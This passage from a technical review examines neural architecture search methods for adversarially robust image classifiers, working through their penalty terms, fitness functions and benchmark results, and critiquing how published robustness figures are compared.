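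$$R = -\frac{\delta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|J_k(x_i)\|_q.$$

$J_k$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $k$, $\delta$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $q$ depends on the type of budget. Small class scores would also lower this penalty, but they would raise the ordinary loss $L$, which limits this effect. The search takes about 4 GPU days with the certified bound and 0.4 with the Jacobian.

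AdvRush, by Mok and colleagues, penalises curvature. It estimates how much the gradient of the loss changes between a validation image and a point a short distance away:

$$R = \big\|\nabla_x L(x + h z) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|, \qquad z = \frac{\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|}.$$

The direction $z$ is the one that FGSM would take, scaled to length 1. Mok and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5, which moves each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.027, or about 7/255, if the values run from 0 to 1. The penalty thus measures curvature over roughly the distance that a real attack covers. It needs only one extra gradient with respect to the image, plus the differentiation of the penalty itself. The loss of an untrained network contains no useful information about curvature, so the search runs for 50 rounds without the penalty and then ten with it.

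Like the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the penalty does not measure the slope of the loss. Mok and colleagues justify it with a theorem that relates the loss under attack to the largest curvature. The theorem assumes that all the compared networks have the same clean loss and that the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. There is no reason to expect either condition to hold when a search compares different architectures.

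RNAS, which Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Neural Architecture Search*, proposed, puts the same term in both losses. If $D$ measures the difference between the supernet's outputs $m$ for two images, the term is

$$R = \max_{x' \in S(x)} D\big(m(x'), m(x)\big),$$

where $S(x)$ contains all the images within the perturbation budget. The algorithm approximates the maximum with ten-step PGD, on training images when it updates $w$ and on validation images when it updates $\alpha$. The search took 4.3 GPU days. After adversarial training, the network it found had 86.30% clean accuracy and 52.65% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

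To save time, Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the PGD examples with random noise from the same budget. The search took 0.5 GPU days, but robust accuracy fell to 47.52%, below the 50.45% they list for plain DARTS. Random noise is a poor substitute because most of its effects cancel, so a network can be stable under noise and still be very fragile under attack. In a linear unit with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the worst change within the budget moves the output by 3,072 times what a single input can contribute, while uniform random noise typically moves it by about 32 times as much as a single input can.

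Each of these terms refers to a single perturbation budget or distance. Wsr-NAS instead searches for robustness across a wide range of attack strengths. Running seven-step PGD at five strengths would need 35 gradients per batch, so the method uses an estimator of adversarial noise. Gambella and colleagues report a search time of about 3.6 to 4 GPU days, 78.30% clean accuracy and 67.20% accuracy under FGSM. They give no perturbation budget for the FGSM figure, and a single result under a one-step attack is weak evidence of robustness across strengths.

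### A limit on the architecture weights

RACL, from Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, restricts the architecture weights through a formula for the Lipschitz constant. Each operation $o$ has a constant $\lambda_o$: 0 for zeroize, 1 for a skip connection or max pooling, and the largest singular value of the weights for a convolution. RACL uses one set of architecture weights, $\alpha$, for the operations on an edge and another, $\beta$, for the edges entering a node. The formula multiplies a constant $C$, which covers the final classifier and the loss function, by a factor $s_j$ for every node $j$ in every cell:

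$$\lambda \leq C \prod_{\text{cells}}\; \prod_{\text{nodes } j} s_j, \qquad s_j = \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} \Big( \sum_{o} \alpha_{ij,o}\, \lambda_o \Big).$$

Suppose an edge gives a weight of 0.5 to a convolution with constant 3, 0.3 to a skip connection, 0.1 to max pooling and 0.1 to zeroize. The edge's weighted sum of constants is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.9. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the convolution to the skip connection lowers the sum to 1.5. If every edge changes in the same way, the product over 32 nodes (eight cells with four intermediate nodes each) falls by a factor of almost 2,000. The formula therefore pushes the search strongly away from convolutions, and only the ordinary loss counteracts this.

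The product is not a strict upper bound, although the paper treats it as one. If the first node in a cell halves the cell's input and the second copies the same input, the product is 0.5. But the cell outputs both nodes, so a change to its input still reaches the output at full size. The formula is better understood as a penalty that tends to favour less sensitive operations.

RACL also treats the architecture weights as uncertain. It draws them from log-normal distributions, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution, so the formula as a whole is approximately log-normal too. The search then requires the formula's value to stay below a target $\lambda^*$ with probability at least $\eta$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, this means

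$$\ln \lambda^* - \mu \geq \Phi^{-1}(\eta)\,\sigma,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, for example, is 1.28. (The algorithm itself uses $\sigma^2$ in place of $\sigma$, which is easier to optimise.) Uncertain choices increase $\sigma$, so the search has to become more certain or lower the average. Removing this part reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 53.29% to 48.12% and hardly changed clean accuracy.

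In the main comparison, the adversarially trained RACL network had 83.89% clean accuracy and 49.34% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Gambella and colleagues list the search as taking about 0.5 GPU days.

### Combining two conflicting gradients

The methods so far add robustness to accuracy with a fixed coefficient. Multiple-gradient descent chooses new coefficients at every step, so that the step improves both objectives if any direction does. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean validation loss with respect to $\alpha$, and $g_a$ the gradient of the adversarial one. The method looks for the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the two:

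$$d = \gamma^* g_c + (1-\gamma^*)\, g_a, \qquad \gamma^* = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{(g_a - g_c)^\top g_a}{\|g_c - g_a\|^2},\, 1\right),\, 0\right).$$

Suppose there are only two architecture weights, with $g_c = (2, 1)$ and $g_a = (-1, 1)$. The objectives conflict over the first weight, because raising it increases the clean loss but lowers the adversarial loss. The difference $g_a - g_c$ is $(-3, 0)$, so the numerator is 3, the denominator is 9 and $\gamma^*$ is 1/3. The combined gradient is

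$$d = \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The search leaves the first weight unchanged and lowers the second. The products $d \cdot g_c$ and $d \cdot g_a$ are both 1, so both losses fall at the same rate. A fixed sum with a coefficient of 0.1 for the adversarial loss would give $(1.9, 1.1)$ instead. Its product with $g_a$ is $-1.9 + 1.1 = -0.8$, so that step would increase the adversarial loss.

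If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $d$ is zero and the search stops, since no small step can improve one objective without harming the other. Unlike a weighted sum, the method can stop at a compromise like candidate C in the first example of a Pareto front. But each run returns only one architecture, which depends on the starting point and the path. Yue and colleagues leave searching for several Pareto-optimal architectures at once to future work.

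E2RNAS was an early use of multiple-gradient descent in architecture search, but the gradients it combined were those of clean loss and parameter count. Compared with fixed, equal weights on these two objectives, the method raised clean accuracy from 94.52% to 95.81% and robust accuracy from 8.11% to 9.61% at the same model size.

ARNAS, by Ou and colleagues, combines clean and adversarial gradients, and also trains the supernet's weights with seven-step PGD. Before combining the gradients, it multiplies the adversarial loss by 0.1. In multiple-gradient descent this small coefficient favours robustness, whereas in a fixed sum it would favour clean accuracy. The method equalises the progress of the two scaled losses, so the original adversarial loss has to fall further to make up for the scaling. In the example, $g_a$ shrinks to $(-0.1, 0.1)$ and $d$ becomes about $(-0.05, 0.12)$, so the original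 adversarial loss falls ten times as fast as the clean loss.

The guarantee that both objectives improve also holds only for small steps along $d$ itself. ARNAS passes $d$ to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each entry and mixes in earlier gradients, so the actual step may still worsen one objective.

After adversarial training, the ARNAS network had the highest robust accuracy in Ou and colleagues' comparison, but multiple-gradient descent explains only part of this. Replacing it with a fixed sum lowered clean accuracy from 85.92% to 85.04%. The design of the search space had a larger effect. ARNAS uses one kind of cell in the first two thirds of the network and another in the last third. With the usual numbers of channels, using two kinds of cell raised accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 51.82% to 52.36%. Keeping the last third as narrow as the middle third, instead of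 doubling its width, raised it to 55.87%. Ou and colleagues chose these widths by comparing a few settings, not by gradient search. The widths also explain why the network needs so much computation per image, which Ou and colleagues suspect contributes to its robustness.

### Why the published results are hard to compare

The table gives results for CIFAR-10. The figures for AdvRush and Wsr-NAS come from Gambella and colleagues, and the accuracies for DSRNA come from Ou and colleagues. The budget is 8/255 unless otherwise noted.

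| Method | Where robustness enters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Final training | Search cost (GPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-free | Supernet training, choice of samples | 82.79% | 52.57% (PGD, 100 steps) | Adversarial | – |
| RACL | Limit on architecture weights | 83.89% | 49.34% (PGD, 20 steps) | Adversarial | 0.5 |
| DSRNA | Outer loss | 80.93% | 48.89% (PGD, 100 steps) | Adversarial | 0.4 or 4 |
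| E2RNAS | Inner loss | 96.36% | 10.21% (PGD, 10 steps, 2/255) | Standard | 0.8 |
| AdvRush | Outer loss | 87.30% | 52.80% (PGD, 100 steps) | Adversarial | – |
| RNAS | Both losses | 86.30% | 52.65% (PGD, 20 steps) | Adversarial | 4.3 |
| Wsr-NAS | Outer search, several strengths | 78.30% | 67.20% (FGSM, budget not listed) | – | 3.6–4 |
| ARNAS | Both losses | 85.92% | 55.43% (PGD, 100 steps) | Adversarial | – |

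The E2RNAS figures come from a different experiment, because the final network had standard training and the attack had a quarter of the usual budget. Differences in training matter even among adversarially trained networks. The DARTS architecture has 44.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD in Dong and colleagues' paper and 50.45% in Ou and colleagues'. This 5.5-point difference is larger than most of the gains reported for these searches.

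The training regime can also change how two architectures compare. RACL leads DARTS by 4.4 points under 20-step PGD in its own paper, by 1.7 in Ou and colleagues' results and by 0.2 in Zhu and colleagues'. Some tables also mix training regimes. In the RACL paper, Dong and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and two RobNet models match those of Guo and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that they copied them. That ResNet-18 has 78.38% clean accuracy, compared with 84.09% for the one in Ou and colleagues' table.

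The networks also differ in size. DSRNA has the lowest clean accuracy in Ou and colleagues' comparison, but at 2.0 million parameters it is also the smallest network. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adjusts the number of cells and channels in the AdvRush and RACL networks to match their complexity before comparing them. Reported search times also depend on the hardware and on whether they include repeated searches.

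### The gap between the mixed network and the final one

DARTS and its robust versions compute their gradients on a supernet whose cell mixes 112 operations, but the final cell keeps only eight of them. A robustness term can therefore make the mixture more robust without making the final cell more robust.

Suppose an edge mixes an operation that multiplies its input by 3 with one that multiplies it by −2, in shares of 51% and 49%. The mixed edge multiplies by 1.53 − 0.98 = 0.55, so it shrinks any perturbation. DARTS keeps only the operation with the larger share, which triples the perturbation. RACL's formula avoids the cancellation by adding the multipliers' absolute values, weighted by share, but it still gives 2.51 for the mixed edge and 3 for the final one.

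Moving weight from all the other operations to zeroize also lowers the sum in RACL's formula, but it may not change the selected cell. DARTS's rule never keeps zeroize, because a layer that rescales each node's output makes zeroize's architecture weight nearly meaningless. If the weights of the other operations shrink in proportion, their order stays the same, and the rule would select the same cell as before.

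Training the final network from scratch removes some of these effects, since the weights no longer have to work as part of a mixture. But the search never measured the robustness of the final network's weights. The final network is also larger, since Liu and colleagues searched with eight cells and built the final network from 20. When they searched with 20 narrower cells instead, the error was slightly higher, at 2.88%.

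As one remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest increasing the share of the highest-weighted operation as the search proceeds. Dividing all the architecture weights by a falling temperature $T$ before computing the shares does this. With two operations at $\alpha = 1.0$ and 0.8, the shares are 55% and 45% at $T = 1$, but 88% and 12% at $T = 0.1$. Near the end of the search, the mixture behaves almost like the discrete network, but early mistakes become harder to correct.

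Another approach looks for architecture weights where small changes hardly affect the validation loss, so that rounding them to a discrete choice harms performance less. Gambella and colleagues describe several searches of this kind, including one that perturbs the architecture weights adversarially. Papers often call such methods robust, as in the title *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019), but the word refers to the stability of the search, not to whether the resulting networks resist adversarial examples.

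*LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025), designed for small robust networks, changes how the search picks the final operations. It estimates how much each component of the search space contributes, then adds beneficial components greedily while keeping the model small. Greedy selection can miss good combinations. Suppose the size limit is 6, and three components contribute 6, 5 and 4 and have sizes 4, 3 and 3. Taking the largest contribution first leaves no room for the others, so the total contribution is 6. The other two components would fit together and contribute 9.

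RobNet avoided mixtures by fine-tuning discrete candidate networks and then attacking them. Its scores still depended on shared weights and brief training. It also had to fine-tune and attack 1,000 networks, whereas DARTS follows the gradient of a single network.

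## Can a search find robust models without adversarial training?

Adversarial training is slow and lowers clean accuracy. A search could avoid both problems if some architectures resisted attacks after standard training alone. Even if none did, the candidates that resist attacks relatively well after standard training might also be the best ones to train adversarially. The search could then adversarially train only the winner instead of thousands of candidates. The evidence for these two possibilities differs.

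### Networks evolved against stored attacks

Vargas and Kotyan (2019), in *Evolving Robust Neural Architectures to Defend from Adversarial Attacks*, claimed to have found a network that is robust because of its structure. Their search, RAS, which Valentim and colleagues call R-NAS, allowed unusual combinations such as fully connected layers between convolutions, because they suspected that earlier searches stayed too close to designs already known to be fragile. A candidate's fitness is its clean accuracy plus its accuracy on the 2,812 stored adversarial examples, which came from attacks on a ResNet, a capsule network and two defended versions of ResNet. In 1,648 examples the attacker changed at most ten pixels by any amount, and in the other 1,164 they changed any number of colour values by at most ten steps each. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue for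 using both types because a network's robustness can differ greatly between them.

The evolved network misclassified 18% of clean test images and 42% of the stored examples. When two existing search methods, DeepArchitect and SMASH, were given the same two goals, their networks misclassified 75% and 82% of the stored examples. Vargas and Kotyan conclude that their network rivals adversarial training.

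But the evolved network was never attacked directly, and it may make different mistakes from the networks that the stored examples were made to fool. The same examples also seem to have been used for both the search and the final comparison, which favours the evolved network. Its clean accuracy of 82% is also low compared with the 89% and 96% that DeepArchitect and SMASH had reached when they searched for accuracy alone.

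*RoCo-NAS* (Geraeinejad, Sinaei and colleagues, 2021) used a larger set of 9,791 stored examples and added computation per image as a third objective. It also ran the same search without the robustness objective, which gives a fairer comparison. The most compact models from the robust search classified 82% of the stored examples correctly, compared with 76% to 80% for those from the search without that objective, but the robust models were up to eight times larger.

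To separate robustness from size, Geraeinejad and colleagues compared two networks with just over three million parameters each. Under PGD, the network from the robust search had 56.56% accuracy and the other had 50.96%. Under another gradient attack, they had 33.78% and 26.55%, respectively. This is better evidence than a score on stored examples, because both attacks target the network being tested. However, it comes from one pair of networks, and the PGD attack in their other comparisons was weak, with a budget of 1, presumably one colour step out of 255.

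### Direct attacks and the size of the task

Devaguptapu and colleagues attacked hand-designed networks and networks found by search, on four datasets, after standard training. None of the searches optimized for robustness. Flowers-102 has 8,189 photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. The table gives the highest accuracy in each group, so different columns may show results from different networks. For ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five predictions.

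| Dataset | FGSM, hand-designed | FGSM, searched | PGD, hand-designed | PGD, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 53.53% | 66.08% | 26.21% | 11.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.90% | 34.93% | 7.37% | 3.09% |
| Flowers-102 | 72.16% | 64.47% | 27.59% | 19.29% |
| ImageNet | 61.89% | 59.56% | 10.46% | 6.48% |

Under FGSM, the searched networks were more robust than the hand-designed ones on the two CIFAR datasets but less robust on the other two. Under ten-step PGD, the hand-designed networks were more robust on all four datasets. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that searched networks become more vulnerable as datasets grow or tasks get harder. Dataset size alone can't explain the pattern, because the searched networks also fell behind on Flowers-102, the smallest of the four.

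The conclusion also depends on which networks count as searched. The ImageNet row leaves out EfficientNet, a family scaled up from a searched base network. EfficientNet-B4 kept 16.99% accuracy under PGD, more than any hand-designed network in the study.

Some of the numbers are suspicious. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 had 2.41% accuracy under PGD but 21.65% under AutoPGD, which should be the stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, examples made against other models reduced DenseNet-169's accuracy to 9.7%, although attacking it directly reduced it only to 26.21%. The transferred examples reduced every network's accuracy to between 8% and 14%, almost regardless of which model they came from. Since chance accuracy is 10%, a fault in how the images were fed to the networks seems more likely than an unusually effective attack.

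Another possible error is applying the perturbation budget after normalisation. Many networks first normalise an image by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the colour range. A change of 8/255 in the original image therefore becomes about 32/255 after normalisation. An attack limited to 8/255 after normalisation can change the original image by only about 2/255.

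In *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*, Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) measured how much this matters for networks from NSGA-Net, an evolutionary search for high accuracy and low computation. When the perturbation limit applied to the image itself, their largest NSGA-Net model had 55.06% accuracy under FGSM and 0.02% under ten steps of BIM, an attack similar to PGD. When the limit applied after normalisation, it had 63.64% and 12.70%. Devaguptapu and colleagues report 66.08% and 11.10% for their NSGA-Net model, which is closer to the second pair of results, so they may have attacked with about a quarter of the stated budget. The comparison between groups could still hold, but at a budget nearer 2/255.

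Devaguptapu and colleagues also asked whether the weakness came from the DARTS search space or from the way methods search it. Networks built from random cells in that space averaged 14.47% accuracy under PGD, compared with 7% to 10% for searched ones, though results varied widely. Combining several small random networks raised this to 21.68%. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space is not the source. But the combined network still did slightly worse than a single ResNet-18, which reached 24.27%.

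### How NERO-Net searches

NERO-Net, which Valentim and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for robust architectures without training the candidates adversarially. They argue that adversarial training during a search hides how much the architecture contributes to robustness. They also object to searching only for a small repeated cell, because that rules out unfamiliar overall structures.

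The search starts from an NSGA-Net architecture with 3.37 million parameters. In each generation, one parent produces four mutated children, and the best of the group becomes the next parent. Mutations can add, copy or remove blocks, change how they connect, and alter settings such as the number of filters. A network can have up to 30 main blocks, each of which may take input from any of the five before it. Every candidate trains for 10 minutes by default and 30 at most. Valentim and colleagues ran the search five times for 100 generations, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

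Mutations can also change the training settings, including the learning rate, batch size and optimiser. This weakens the claim that the search isolates the effect of architecture, since a candidate can score better by training differently. In preliminary experiments, Valentim and colleagues measurably changed the robustness of a fixed architecture by evolving only its training settings.

At first, fitness is only clean accuracy. Once the population's average reaches 80%, the search switches permanently to a score that includes accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. This keeps the search from selecting for robustness among networks that can barely classify. The warm-up was usually short because the starting architecture already worked well, but in one run it lasted until generation 29. The filter for candidates that give nearly every image the same class also rejects those whose training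 loss becomes infinite or undefined.

The best candidates' fitness fell sharply after the switch because their accuracy under attack was low. By the end, accuracy under attack had risen by more than 18 percentage points, and clean accuracy averaged around 80%. Small mutations changed accuracy under attack much less predictably than clean accuracy, which makes gradual improvement through evolution harder.

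### A fitness function that favours clean accuracy

With $C$ for clean accuracy and $A$ for conditional robust accuracy, NERO-Net's fitness is

$$F = \frac{17\,CA}{C + 16A} = \frac{17}{\dfrac{16}{C} + \dfrac{1}{A}}.$$

The second form shows that clean accuracy has 16 times the weight of robust accuracy in the harmonic mean. The winner had $C = 0.8749$ and $A = 0.3325$, so

$$F = \frac{17 \times 0.8749 \times 0.3325}{0.8749 + 16 \times 0.3325} = 0.798.$$

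A hypothetical rival with $C = 0.80$ and $A = 0.50$ would have a fitness of $6.8 / 8.8 = 0.773$ and lose to the winner, even though it would classify 40% of all images correctly under attack, compared with the winner's 29%. With 80% clean accuracy, the rival would need a conditional robust accuracy of about 77% to match the winner's fitness.

Robust accuracy strongly affects fitness only when it is very low. If the winning model's robust accuracy had been 5%, its fitness would have been 0.444. Raising that accuracy to 33% would add 0.35, but doubling it to 66.5% would add only another 0.06. In effect, once a model has moderate resistance to FGSM, its fitness depends mainly on clean accuracy. Valentim and colleagues chose the weight after preliminary experiments, but they don't show how other weights would have changed the outcome.

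### NERO-Net under stronger attacks

Valentim and colleagues trained the winner and the starting architecture ten times each with standard training and ten times each with adversarial training. Both networks used the same settings, this time fixed in advance. All accuracies under attack are conditional, and the L2 budget is 0.5.

| Training | Test | NSGA-Net (start) | NERO-Net (winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
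| Standard | Clean | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Standard | FGSM, 8/255 | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Standard | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 0.00% | 0.13% |
| Standard | PGD, 20 steps, L2 | 0.28% | 8.69% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| Adversarial | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 50.75% | 44.69% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial | Two attacks from AutoAttack, L2 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

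When the winning model received standard training for longer than the search allowed, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 33% to 48%, but it still misclassified almost every image under 20-step PGD. Valentim and colleagues accept that calling it robust would be misleading.

A curved loss can explain the gap between the two attacks. Suppose that moving one input by $\delta$ changes the loss by $2\delta - 100\delta^2$, and the attack can move the input by at most 0.03. The slope is positive at first, so FGSM moves the full 0.03 and changes the loss by 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03, lowering the loss it was meant to raise. A move of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.01, and PGD can find it with small steps. A search that scores candidates with FGSM can therefore reward a curved loss instead of robustness.

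In 2022, Valentim and colleagues had already found signs of this in the starting architecture. Its accuracy was 35.08% under FGSM, 9.28% under FGSM with ten random starting points, and zero under ten-step BIM. Using FGSM with a few random starts would take more computation per candidate, but it would remove much of this false resistance and still leave differences between candidates.

Adversarial training reversed the order of the two networks, leaving the winner less robust to L-infinity attacks than the architecture the search started from. Converted to overall accuracy, the winner's result under AutoAttack was about 34% (0.8408 × 0.4040) and the starting architecture's was about 40% (0.8489 × 0.4713). The NERO-Net abstract gives 40% as the winner's overall accuracy, but that is the conditional figure. The winner is also about eight times as large as the starting architecture, with 26.72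 million parameters.

The winner had a higher overall accuracy under L2 attacks, about 60% against 52%. This is the most interesting result in NERO-Net's favour, because neither the search nor the training used L2 attacks. Valentim and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four methods for this test, both based on gradients. They report that the other two had added less than 0.1 percentage points under L-infinity and that initial checks suggested the same for L2, so leaving them out probably changes little.

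It isn't clear that the robustness objective produced this advantage. DENSER, the evolutionary method from which NERO-Net descends, searched only for accuracy. After standard training, its network kept 18.10% overall accuracy in the 2022 tests under an L2 attack with 50 steps and ten random starts. NERO-Net's winner kept about 8% under an L2 attack with 20 steps. The two networks were trained under different settings, but the comparison shows that a search can find some L2 resistance without optimizing for it.

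### Why did the starting architecture train better?

Valentim and colleagues offer two explanations for the L-infinity result. The winner is much larger, so it may need more data and time for adversarial training to converge. The shared training settings may also suit small networks better, in which case the winner could improve with its own settings.

One could first attack both networks on their training images. If the winner also does badly there, it has not finished learning, and longer training should help. If it does well on training images but poorly on test images, it has overfitted, and more of the same training could make it worse. Testing the second explanation requires tuning the training settings of both networks with equal effort, because the starting architecture might improve just as much as the winner.

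Other results give limited support to the idea that size is the problem. *RobArch* (2023) trained networks of several sizes with the same fast form of adversarial training. Its largest, with 104 million parameters, beat the 60-million-parameter ResNet-152 both on clean images and under attack. Large networks can therefore do well without individual training settings, although *RobArch* had also used this training method to develop its architectures. *RobArch* also found that three networks ranked in the same order under fast and standard adversarial training. If that holds more widely, changing the training method may not be enough to put NERO-Net ahead.

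A third explanation is that a network's resistance to FGSM after standard training is a poor guide to how robust adversarial training can make it. Valentim and colleagues leave this open, but they could test it by training, say, 50 networks from their five runs with both standard and adversarial training, then computing the rank correlation between the two sets of robustness results. A low correlation would mean that the search had optimised the wrong quantity, regardless of how well the final training was tuned.

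Another missing comparison is a search from the same starting point with clean accuracy as its only objective. Such a search might also find large networks with better L2 robustness. Without it, it is unclear whether the differences between the two networks in the table come from the robustness objective, the larger search space or the extra parameters.

### How far structure alone can go

Standard training doesn't optimize for stability under attack, because the loss depends only on unaltered images. The architecture determines which functions the network can compute, and training selects one of them. An architecture could guarantee stability by limiting how much each layer can amplify a change, whatever the weights. But the ordinary convolutions in NERO-Net's and DARTS's search spaces have no such limit, so training can still produce weights that make the network fragile. The limit might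 also make similar classes harder to tell apart, because the network couldn't amplify small differences between them.

Structure still affects robustness at small perturbation budgets. Jung and colleagues found measurable differences at 1/255 between networks with the same standard training. These differences could matter where an attacker can make only very small changes, or where losing 8 to 10 points of clean accuracy to adversarial training is unacceptable. At the usual budget of 8/255, though, no network with standard training has withstood a properly applied iterative attack.

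The claim that standard training can identify good candidates for adversarial training has better support. Mok and colleagues searched without adversarial training and penalised curvature instead of scoring candidates with FGSM. Their network, AdvRush, reached 55.91% accuracy under FGSM after standard training, and was also the most robust in their comparison after all the networks received the same adversarial training. NERO-Net is a counterexample, so success seems to depend on what the search measures. One winning network from each method is not enough evidence to determine which measure works in general.

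Later studies often omit the strongest test. Zhu and colleagues, for example, attacked their networks only with FGSM after standard training, and used PGD only after adversarial training. Without PGD tests after standard training, their study could not detect the kind of failure found in NERO-Net's PGD results.

The choice of attack matters even more when a search can invent new structures, because structure alone can cause gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in networks with an added convolutional front end and a skip connection, even though every part is differentiable. A search could find a similar design and score it highly. NERO-Net's winner probably avoided masking, since PGD was much more effective against it than FGSM. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021)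 lists this as a sign of unmasked gradients.

Plotting the loss around a few images is another check that needs little compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used such a plot to show that a defence's loss was so jagged that gradient attacks got stuck. The designers of a search could not inspect thousands of candidates this way, but they could easily inspect the few they intend to train fully.

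## How much does searching for robustness gain over searching for accuracy?

Most published comparisons mix the effect of the search objective with differences in training, network size and search method. Two datasets make it easier to isolate the objective's effect, because each holds results for all 6,466 distinct NAS-Bench-201 networks. A search can look up every candidate's scores, and researchers can compare the network it selects with the best one in the whole space. In the most direct test so far, networks found by searching for accuracy under PGD attack were at most 0.3 percentage points more accurate under that attack than networks found by searching for clean accuracy.

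### Two datasets on the same networks

Jung and colleagues used the published weights of the NAS-Bench-201 networks, which come from 200 epochs of standard training. They attacked 19,398 trained networks with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack at budgets from 0.1/255 upwards. They covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and 16 by 16 pixel images, and also tested the CIFAR networks on corrupted images.

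Wu and colleagues trained the same architectures adversarially on the same three image collections and called the result NAS-RobBench-201. They trained each network for 50 rounds with seven-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, using three random seeds. They then tested the networks against FGSM and 20-step PGD at 3/255 and 8/255, and against AutoAttack at 8/255.

Wu and colleagues write that they normalised the images before the attack, which can shrink the real budget to about a quarter of the stated one and could have spoiled the results. The budget does not seem to have shrunk, judging by their most robust network, whose 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 are close to RobNet-large's 78.57% and 49.24%.

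### Do accuracy and robustness rank networks in the same order?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s places in the two rankings of $n$ networks, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For example, if five networks come 1st to 5th on one measure and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on the other, the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

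Wu and colleagues computed the coefficient for CIFAR-10 within and between the two datasets. The attacks have a budget of 8/255.

| Rankings compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean and PGD, both after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| FGSM and PGD, both after adversarial training | 0.998 |
| Clean and PGD, both after standard training | 0.322 |
| FGSM and PGD, both after standard training | 0.487 |
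| PGD after adversarial training, PGD after standard training | 0.382 |
| PGD after adversarial training, FGSM after standard training | 0.937 |
| PGD after adversarial training, clean after standard training | 0.970 |

Among adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy almost determines the PGD ranking, but among networks with standard training the two are only weakly related. The PGD ranking after standard training also poorly predicts the ranking after adversarial training, so Wu and colleagues warn against using Jung and colleagues' data to choose an architecture for adversarial training.

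NERO-Net left open whether a network's resistance to FGSM after standard training predicts how robust adversarial training can make it. The last two rows show that it does across this search space, but that clean accuracy after standard training is an even better predictor. Clean accuracy also requires no attack to measure and is already listed in the original NAS-Bench-201 table.

### Why the rankings disagree after standard training

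Accuracies under PGD at 8/255 are too close to zero to be much use for ranking networks. One of the networks that Jung and colleagues attacked has 85.6% clean accuracy. Under PGD, its accuracy falls to 29.5% at a budget of 1/255, 3.4% at 2/255 and 0.2% at 3/255, and rounds to zero at 4/255 and 8/255. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) describes the scores at 8/255 as near zero across the dataset and therefore uninformative.

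Chance has a large effect on scores this low. Suppose two equally robust networks each classify about ten of 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Such counts typically vary by about three, so one network could easily score 0.07% and the other 0.13%. In a crowded ranking, that gap could separate them by hundreds of places. The constant classifier in this space also outranks every accurate network that PGD has reduced to zero, because it keeps its 10% accuracy under any attack.

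If the ranking reflects a real property of the architectures, it should carry over from one image dataset to another. In Jung and colleagues' data, the FGSM rankings carry over to some extent, but under attacks with many steps the correlations between datasets are close to zero or negative. Wu and colleagues found that when the architectures were adversarially trained, their rankings by average robust accuracy agreed closely across all three datasets.

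The low coefficients therefore reflect the perturbation budget more than standard training. At 1/255, where the same networks still differ measurably, the rankings might agree much better with those after adversarial training, but Wu and colleagues compared the two datasets only at 8/255.

### Why they agree after adversarial training

Overall robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by conditional robust accuracy. If conditional robust accuracy is about the same for every network, clean accuracy determines the ranking. Some of Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of this. They grouped the cells by how many of the six edges are "zeroize" and reported the most robust network in each group. The last column is PGD accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

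| Zeroize edges | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | Conditional robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 79.3% | 48.0% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 78.4% | 47.1% | 60.1% |
| 3 | 74.6% | 44.4% | 59.6% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 60.0% |

From the first row to the last, clean accuracy falls by 26 points while conditional robust accuracy barely changes. The weakest network is less robust overall because it classifies fewer clean images correctly. The sample is only five networks, each the best of its group, but the pattern is consistent with the correlation of 0.985.

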